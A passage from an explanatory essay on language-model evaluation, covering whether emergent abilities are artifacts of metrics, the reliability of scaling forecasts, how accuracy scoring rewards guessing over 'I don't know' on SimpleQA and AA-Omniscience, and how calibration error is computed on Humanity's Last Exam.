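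Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, which makes a considerable difference to exact-match accuracy. Suppose the per-token accuracy q is 0.8 and answers have five tokens. Exact match is 80% if all the errors fall in the same fifth of the answers, but zero if every answer contains exactly one error. The average number of wrong tokens per answer is 1.0 in both cases, so a partial-credit score does not determine how many answers are fully right.

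### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. They scored the same outputs in two ways. By exact match, the models showed a jump on answers of four or five digits. By token edit distance, which counts the tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, the models improved gradually with size. The difference between the curves must come from the metric, because nothing else changed.

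They then generated more test questions. Every model, including the smallest, got answers exactly right more often than chance. Exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as q^L predicts. The small models could therefore sometimes do the arithmetic, although earlier results had suggested they couldn't do it at all.

The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. In a hand-made list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, jumps appeared under only four of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Two of those metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92% of the listed abilities. The jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA, a family of Google models, with the Brier score, a continuous measure based on the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options.

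The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a metric that most tasks use will show most of the jumps whatever their cause. The figure means little without the share of all tasks that used those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways and that the other metrics showed no jump. They also ran an automatic search for jumps, which divided the total gain by the typical step between neighboring model sizes. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci object in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) that this search counted only ratios above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a ratio of 8.5, so the search would not count the jump from 20% to 90%.

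For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues set out to create jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped. Other networks got steadily better at classifying handwritten characters, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the metric required several characters in a row to be right. These experiments prove that a metric can produce a jump from smooth changes, but not that metrics produced the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

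### Partial credit and useful answers

Rescoring an output doesn't make it more useful. Someone who asks for a sum usually needs every digit to be right, so the exact-match rate measures the ability that matters to them. That rate can rise steeply while q rises gradually.

Berti and colleagues add that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If each digit is a token, an output of 2,724 for 4,237 + 5,487 is only one edit away from the right answer, 9,724, even though it is wrong by 7,000. If the right answer is 10,000, an output of 9,999 is off by one but needs five edits. Edit distance can show that outputs are changing before any of them is right, but a low distance doesn't mean that a model is nearly able to add.

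Berti and colleagues also criticize the retest with more questions because its graphs have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up as much space as a rise from 1% to 10%. On an ordinary scale, accuracy on the longer answers still went from below 10% to nearly 100%. The figures from Ganguli and colleagues give a rough estimate of the metric's effect. If the three digits of each sum are independent, exact-match scores of 8% and 80% correspond to a per-digit accuracy q of about 0.43 and 0.93. Per-digit accuracy itself therefore roughly doubles, and exact match turns that into a tenfold rise.

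One of Berti and colleagues' counterexamples is less convincing. They argue that performance on French-to-English translation still jumps when partial credit is given, because the jump appears under BLEU, a score that compares short runs of words with a reference translation. But BLEU can fall to zero when no run of four words matches, and Schaeffer and colleagues class it as a sharp metric.

### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

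Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested saved copies throughout training on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. When they plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size, the points for the three sizes fell on nearly the same curve.

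Du and colleagues found that scores on eight of twelve benchmarks improved from the start. Scores on the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese) stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The threshold remained when they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics, including the probability of the right option.

They also dispute the rescoring of LaMDA. A model that always puts full confidence in option A can improve its Brier score by spreading its confidence evenly over the options, without learning anything about the questions. Smooth improvement up to the score of a uniform guess is therefore not evidence that the model's ability is growing.

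The MMLU and C-Eval results are hard to explain by the metric alone. However, scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so Du and colleagues found a late start more than a sudden leap. Forecasts based on earlier scores would still miss the improvement. For GSM8K they used only exact match, so the original objection still applies there. The threshold of 2.2 has no general meaning, because training losses are comparable only between models with the same data and the same way of splitting text into tokens.

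Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found sharper jumps during training. They examined Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs at each size, each from a different random starting point. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence by giving a single token. The probability of the right token stayed very low for part of the training, then leaped between one saved copy of the model and the next. Because the answer was only one token long, multiplying the probabilities of several tokens can't explain the jump.

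The timing of the jump varied from run to run, and some of the smaller models never showed it. It came earlier on average in larger models, and it occurred in all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes. The jump coincided with a change in the models' attention patterns, which control how much a model draws on each earlier token. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of 16 components from just after the jump into the version from just before it, they recovered most of the improvement. This ties the jump to a change inside the model, which would remain however the answers were scored. However, the evidence comes from very small models and mainly from single prompts. If a model learns to handle different prompts at different times, its average score on a benchmark may still rise smoothly.

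Random starting points in training may also explain why researchers disagree about similar curves. Zhao and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Berti and colleagues, trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes. Near the size at which an ability seemed to emerge, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the split persisted under a continuous metric. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. A graph with one run per size can therefore show a jump or a gentle slope depending on chance. A developer who can afford only one run at the largest size can't rely on the smooth average to predict whether that run will succeed.

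Data from large numbers of models suggest that ability changes gradually. Sun and Wang (2025), also described by Berti and colleagues, analyzed sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models from a public leaderboard. They found no sharp transition on any of the 12 benchmarks, although the gains were uneven and some scores fell at large sizes. This result doesn't rule out jumps within a model family, because pooling models from many developers could blur jumps that occur at different sizes in different families. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of research into how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them, and leaves open which jumps reflect a real internal change.

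### Forecasting scores from smaller models

A smooth metric doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. Suppose a task needs 100 tokens in a row to be right, and a developer correctly predicts that per-token accuracy, q, will be between 0.98 and 0.99. If errors are independent, the exact-match rate could be anywhere from 13% to 37%.

Continuous metrics can be hard to predict too. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how multiple-choice scores become less correlated with training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. On ARC-Challenge's school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the score also took account of the probabilities of the wrong options, only about 40% of questions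 had a correlation that high. Using the Brier score didn't restore the correlation, and using accuracy weakened it further.

The wrong options matter because a model can become more confident in them too. If the probability of the right answer rises from 2% to 4% while that of a wrong answer rises from 1% to 5%, the model gives the right answer more probability than before but now gets the question wrong. The 2023 paper suggested that continuous metrics were probably better for forecasting. The later evidence suggests that the log probability of the right answer is easy to forecast largely because it leaves out the probabilities of the wrong options, which also affect the score.

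Forecasts of benchmark scores have a mixed record. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Small differences in set-up could change the pattern. Results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another that used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also finds that choosing metrics carefully reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it.

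Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by holding the training recipe fixed. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to compute on 12 benchmarks, using the formula

−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula has the same shape as the 2023 model of exact match, with compute in place of parameters and the length of the answer absorbed into A. It predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, and 5.6 points on GSM8K. Exact-match accuracy can therefore be predictable without any change of metric.

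Other methods also work in favorable conditions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. However, the network relies on accuracy already observed earlier in training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a project in which continuous metrics made several benchmarks over 80% predictable from experiments with 0.01% of the final compute. The project aimed to choose between sets of training data, and a developer can often tell which of two sets will give better results without being able to predict the scores.

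Forecasts based on pretraining, the initial phase of learning from text, also miss the effects of later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that further training, for example to follow instructions, can shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute.

The accuracy of the forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues also depends on fitting the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. A developer can therefore use the formula to estimate how far an ability will grow once smaller models have begun to show it, but not for an ability that every smaller model appears to lack, which is the case that worried Ganguli and colleagues.

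## Accuracy and "I don't know": the SimpleQA results

Accuracy counts "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, even when the wrong answer does more harm. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this scoring can change which of two models looks better. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Another language model graded each response as right, wrong or no answer.

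### Two models and four scores

GPT-5-mini abstained on most of the questions, while o4-mini answered nearly all of them. Four scores can be computed from the same three counts.

| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| **Accuracy** | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| **Right minus wrong** | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| **Wrong, as a share of attempted answers** | 57% | 79% |
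| **Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly** | 25% | 97% |

The more accurate model is o4-mini, which gave about 200 more right answers than GPT-5-mini. It also gave about 2,400 more wrong answers, which accuracy does not penalize. Subtracting a point for each error puts GPT-5-mini far ahead. Even subtracting a tenth of a point per error would put it ahead, at 13.9 to o4-mini's 12.9.

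The share of attempted answers that are wrong matters most to someone who has just received an answer. More than half of GPT-5-mini's answers were wrong, so its caution didn't make it trustworthy on these questions. The last row measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. GPT-5-mini's figure of 25% is easy to misread as meaning that three-quarters of its answers were right.

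OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the same research, gives different figures for the two models. The GPT-5 model was right on 22% of questions, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%, while o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The accuracy gap is smaller here and the abstention rate is 11 points lower, so the exact numbers depend on the set-up, but the GPT-5 model still abstains much more often than o4-mini and is wrong much less often.

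### Why guessing always beats abstaining

Suppose a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. If a model's best guess has probability x of being right, guessing earns x points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score whenever x is above zero.

If a model assigns probabilities to a finite number of possible answers, on the assumption that one of them is right, at least one answer must have a probability above zero, because the probabilities add up to at least 1. Abstaining always scores zero, so it is never the model's best response. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

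The proof covers only tests that give an abstention zero points. It doesn't apply to the BBQ items described earlier, where "not enough information" can be the right answer. It also doesn't show that benchmarks have led models to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has happened because developers use scores to choose training data, methods and models. Their argument is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models under different scoring rules.

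"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also explains why models have to guess at some facts. It proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a model fresh from pretraining will have an error rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model can be expected to give false birthdays at least 20% of the time. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The result holds even if the training data contain no errors, but it assumes that the facts follow no pattern. It also applies to models before the later stages of training, which can teach them to abstain.

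Web search fills many of these gaps. It doesn't remove the incentive, because accuracy still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

### Ten popular evaluations

To see how common this kind of scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from four prominent leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which don't offer it as an option, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software problems and scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a failed fix. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also uses accuracy as its main score. It reports calibration error too, but Kalai and colleagues don't consider that a proper measure of hallucination.

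The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The instructions are to give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so "I don't know" may score below an invented answer.

The ten evaluations were chosen for their prominence, so they aren't a random sample, and Kalai and colleagues looked at the leaderboards in mid-2025. Still, a separate hallucination benchmark will have little influence if a more cautious model loses points on tests this prominent.

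### The price of an error

An error penalty changes the best strategy. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A guess with probability x of being right earns on average

x − L(1 − x),

which is above zero exactly when

x > L/(1 + L).

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 90%. With no penalty, as in ordinary accuracy, the threshold is zero.

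The correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests is a special case. With m options, a penalty of 1/(m − 1) for each wrong answer sets the threshold for answering at 1/m, the success rate of a blind guess. If a model answers every question, subtracting the total penalty from its right answers gives the same score as the formula for k in the discussion of MMLU.

An evaluator can also reward abstentions instead of penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t = L/(1 + L), the confidence threshold for answering is again t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scale into the one that penalizes errors, so both rank models in the same order.

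Exams have long used such penalties. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) mention India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the 2026 paper. People who sit these exams know the rules, but evaluators usually don't tell a language model about the penalty and apply it only when they add up the score. The model therefore can't adjust its threshold, and its score depends partly on whether its usual level of caution suits the penalty the evaluator chose.

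Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" questions, which state the scoring rule in the prompt. For example, a wrong answer might lose three points, or an abstention might earn 75% of the credit for a right answer. If there is no penalty for errors, the prompt includes an instruction to make a best guess. The same questions then test both the model's knowledge and whether it can adjust its caution to the scoring rule.

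### What stating the rule changed

Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models with a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice, then checks whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows average scores per question with and without this consistency check. The accuracy columns have no penalty for errors, and the other two subtract one point for each error.

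| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Right minus wrong, rule not stated | Right minus wrong, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

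When the prompt didn't state a rule, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. That developer would have missed that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of all questions to 9%, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. The check withheld roughly two wrong answers for every right one, so it improves the score only if each wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

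With the rule stated, the check raised every score in the table except accuracy, which Kalai and colleagues raised with a different method. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so they replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of two answers. Gemini's rise in accuracy from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore measures the benefit of a second attempt, not abstention. Both methods also take three calls to the model per question instead of one, and the experiment did not adjust for the extra computation.

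Telling the models the penalty for wrong answers helped even without the check. Grok 4's right-minus-wrong score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The ranking also changed. Claude Opus 4.5, which was last on accuracy, was narrowly second on right minus wrong when the models didn't know the penalty, but last when they did. Its second place probably came more from a cautious default than from a better sense of what it knew. Kalai and colleagues ran every model on default settings and warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison.

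The models also followed the stated rules imperfectly. They generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, which is worse than a model would score by refusing every question.

The two smaller models also changed places when told to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, a statistically significant difference. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% of questions, but its right answers rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the new ones were right, compared with 43% of its original answers. GPT-5-mini had therefore been fairly good at identifying the questions it would get wrong, and its lower original accuracy was due to caution rather than a lack of knowledge relative to o4-mini.

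### Objections to penalties and stated rules

People who use chatbots rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so the model has to work out that a wrong capacity limit for an elevator matters more than a wrong expansion of an acronym. A test that states the penalty for wrong answers can show that a model follows a given threshold, but not that it would choose a sensible one unprompted. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use in this respect. Such tests could also measure a model's judgement of the stakes if the evaluator set a suitable penalty for each question, but someone would have to put a number on each kind of harm.

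The penalties are also arbitrary. Nothing about a history question makes a wrong answer three times as bad as a right answer is good. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the choice matters less once the model is given the penalty, because a single model can then be the best at every threshold. But one model may still lead at a penalty of one point and another at nine, and then someone has to decide which penalty suits the job. Reporting scores at several penalties at least lets readers make that decision.

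Abstention can also hide knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 37% to 46% when prompted to guess. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do, for example when testing for dangerous knowledge, should therefore ask for a best guess on every question and measure caution separately.

Grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out much of what a careful person would say. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful answer to a question about a birthday, and so is "I would guess 1846, but check". A grader has to put each of these into one of the three categories. Kalai and colleagues describe their categories as deliberately simple and would like evaluations to handle hedged answers too.

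### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers, which the company Artificial Analysis runs on new models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health and software engineering. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, so the benchmark may favor models of the same family. The models have no search tools. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so the scoring rule is only partly disclosed.

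A grading model labels each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. If the exact answer is 24.8, for instance, "25" is partly right. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 were more accurate (39% against 36%). A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a penalty of half a point might work better. In practice, even the model that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions.

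Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis introduced a version with 3,000 questions in October 2026, after removing those that had become too easy. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. A model that refused every question would still score zero, which is no longer competitive.

### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

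AA-Omniscience also reports a hallucination rate, which it computes as

wrong/(partly right + wrong + not attempted).

The denominator is every question the model didn't get fully right. On this measure, GPT-5-mini scored 25% and o4-mini 97% in the SimpleQA comparison. OpenAI's blog post instead uses "rate of hallucination" for the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly, which gives 21% and 77%. A reader might reasonably expect a third definition, the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which gives 57% and 79%.

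The choice of definition can reverse a comparison between models. In the launch results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while Grok 4 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 64%. Haiku was therefore wrong on about 22% of all questions and Grok 4 on about 39%. Haiku declined to answer much more often, but when it did answer, it was wrong 58% of the time, compared with 50% for Grok 4, leaving aside partly right answers.

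Jackson and colleagues' description of the hallucination rate doesn't match their formula. They describe it as how many of the questions a model couldn't get right it attempted anyway, as a share, which would include partly right answers, but the formula counts only wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the original questions, got 67.2% right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Counting every unsuccessful attempt would give about 80%, so the published figure follows the formula.

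Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nine points higher than the 63.6% of its predecessor, Fable 5. As a share of all questions, though, wrong answers rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8%. Right answers rose by the same amount, from 65.4% to 67.2%, so the two models' net scores were level. The news site The Decoder reports a larger increase for Claude Opus 5, which scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8 on the main measure but had a hallucination rate of 50%, up 14 points.

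A model with little factual knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate if it declines questions it can't answer. On an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the very small MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%. A model that refused every question would score 0%. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tended to have more factual knowledge but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates.

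The leading models on the current version show why users must decide how heavily to penalize errors. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score imply that it is wrong on about 12% of all questions, which puts its hallucination rate at about 57%. Suppose another model had a hallucination rate of 4% and an accuracy of 50%. It would be wrong on only 2% of questions, but its net score would be 48, below Fable's 67. With a penalty of nine points per error, it would score 32 and Fable about −29. Fable might well abstain more if its instructions stated that penalty, but only a test with an open rubric could show whether it would.

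Artificial Analysis now includes both measures in its Intelligence Index, an overall score for language models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. This gives abstention some value on a prominent leaderboard, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, but it can also lower a model's score when the model gets one more question right. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had abstained on, the rate rises to 10 out of 19, or 53%. The extra right answer adds 0.10 points to the index and the higher rate removes 0.13, so the overall score falls slightly. Fable 5.2's results are close to those in this example. Right minus wrong avoids this problem because a new right answer always raises it.

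Developers also publish hallucination rates from their own tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the figure for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's launch announcement changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later returned to 4.2%. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that it had corrected the announcement to give its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that OpenAI's technical document on the model barely describes the test and omits the number of questions. Readers therefore have too little detail to judge whether chance could explain a 2.2-point change, or to compare Astra's 4.2% with the Gemini 4 models' 4%.

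## Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

A model can answer every question and state its confidence in each answer, instead of abstaining when it is unsure. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) records both. Phan, Gatti and colleagues presented it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) as a harder alternative to saturated tests such as MMLU. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, built the exam with nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions.

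HLE has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, and the organizers keep another set private to detect models that have learned the public ones. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and the rest need a short, exact answer. One question is how many paired tendons a certain bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organizers tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter and went to human reviewers.

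For each question, the model gives its reasoning, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, checks the answer against the answer key. The eight models in the launch results got between 2.7% and 13.4% of the questions right, with calibration errors of 73 to 89 points. The top model on the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, gets 54.8% right, with a calibration error of 39 points.

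Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original exam as a legacy evaluation and instead uses HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions released in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on HLE-Diamond.

### Computing the error

A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether 70% confidence was suitable. Evaluators therefore group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's mean confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Here are invented results for 100 answers.

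| Answers in group | Mean confidence | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 15 | 30% | 60 points |
| 30 | 40% | 6 | 20% | 20 points |
| 20 | 10% | 2 | 10% | 0 points |

The average-gap version, usually called expected calibration error, weights each gap by the group's share of all the answers:

0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 36 points.

The root-mean-square version squares the gaps, averages them with the same weights and takes the square root:

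√(0.5 × 60² + 0.3 × 20² + 0.2 × 0²) ≈ 44 points.

HLE uses the root-mean-square version of calibration error. Squaring gives large gaps more influence, so this version is never lower than the average gap, and the two are equal only when every group has the same gap. A 44 on HLE therefore can't be compared directly with a 44 from a study that averages the gaps. Neither version shows whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

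### The effect of accuracy

A model that states 90% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 80 points if 10% of its answers are right and 40 points if half of them are. The error falls only because more answers are right. In both cases, the stated confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

The same arithmetic affects the HLE results. A model that gave 100% confidence for every answer would have a calibration error of 100 minus its accuracy, which gives a baseline for each model. The table's figures for GPT-4o and o1 come from the launch results. The next four rows come from Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale AI's figures from May 2026, and the last two come from the current leaderboard.

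| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Current second place | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Current first place | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is 38 points lower than GPT-4o's, but slightly higher as a share of the baseline (95%, against 91%). The whole improvement comes from more right answers. The second-place model has almost the same accuracy as Gemini and an error of only 20. Its average confidence can't be much above 67%, because average confidence and accuracy never differ by more than the calibration error. That model therefore does report more doubt than Gemini, although its calibration error doesn't show whether it doubts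 the right answers or the wrong ones.

The way the organizers chose the questions also inflated the early calibration errors. A model that states 70% confidence on 1,000 candidate questions and gets 700 right is perfectly calibrated. The filter removes those 700. If the model repeats its answers to the other 300, it still states 70% confidence but gets none right, so its calibration error is 70 points. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that low accuracy at launch was partly by design. The high calibration error was also partly a result of that design, at least for the models that served as the filter.

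Wrong answer keys matter more as accuracy rises. A 2025 investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the keys for HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, according to an earlier version of Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*. HLE's organizers partly replicated the finding. If 10% of the keys in a subject are wrong, a model that answers every question in that subject correctly and with full confidence will have a calibration error of about 10 points.

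### Calibration error and hallucination

Phan and colleagues interpreted the high calibration errors at the benchmark's launch as a sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues give two counterexamples. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, even though all its answers are false. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has the maximum error of 100 points, even though it never hallucinates.

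Nobody is likely to build the second model, though it is logically possible. A realistic model could resemble the first, for example by getting 5% of a hard test right and stating 5% confidence in every answer. It would be perfectly calibrated, but 95% of its answers would be false. The harm from those answers depends on whether anyone looks at the stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that many applications would be better off withholding such answers, especially from users who ignore warnings. Software can at least do this automatically when the stated confidence is low.

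The counterexamples show that calibration error does not measure hallucination, but Phan and colleagues interpreted their own results correctly. With only 8% of answers right, underconfidence could not produce a calibration error of 83 points, so the models must have been giving wrong answers with high confidence. This inference gets weaker as accuracy rises, because underconfidence could then also produce a large error.

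### Group size and chance

The code that computes HLE's calibration error sorts the answers by confidence and splits them into groups of equal size. *AssertBench* (2025) describes the same procedure with groups of 50, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of automated proof in theoretical computer science, sets the group size to 40 for its 398 problems. Other evaluators divide the confidence scale into ten equal ranges, which can put nearly all of a very confident model's answers into one group.

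Putting answers into large groups can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 50 with 10% confidence, of which 30% are right. As two groups, the answers have a calibration error of 20 points. As one group, they have a mean confidence of 50% and an accuracy of 50%, so the error is zero. Scale Labs describes a well-calibrated model as one whose average confidence is similar to its accuracy. This model would meet that description even though it is overconfident in the first 50 answers and underconfident in the rest.

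Small groups have the opposite problem, because chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model states 50% confidence on every question, the share of right answers in a group of 100 will typically differ from 50% by about 5 points, so the root-mean-square error will be about 5 points instead of zero. With groups of 10 it will be about 16 points, and with groups of one it will be exactly 50. Adding more groups of the same size doesn't reduce the error, because the gaps are squared and those in opposite directions don't cancel.

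This bias inflates small errors much more than large ones. Chance gaps of 5 points raise a true error of 5 to about 7, but a true error of 80 only to about 80.2. The bias was negligible in the launch results and will matter more as models become better calibrated. Scale Labs gives a margin of about 2 points either way for the leading models' accuracy, but no margin for calibration error.

### Ways of obtaining confidence

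HLE uses the confidence that a model states as a number, which an evaluator can get from almost any model that follows instructions. An evaluator can also measure confidence by the probability that a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. This is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. For a longer answer, the evaluator can multiply the token probabilities, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer, and the model's confidence is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "1846" and "in 1846".

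Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) also tested a method called P(True) in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*. The model reads the question and its own proposed answer, then chooses between two options, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". The evaluator uses the model's probability for the "correct" option, rather than its choice, as its confidence, after rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 100%.

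Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to sample several answers to the same question and count how many agree. If seven out of ten give the same date, the confidence is 70%. Sampling multiplies the compute needed, and a model that gives the same wrong answer all ten times gets a confidence of 100%.

The choice of method can greatly change the results. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured both token probabilities and stated confidence for five small models on the same MMLU-Pro questions. The table gives the average-gap error in points.

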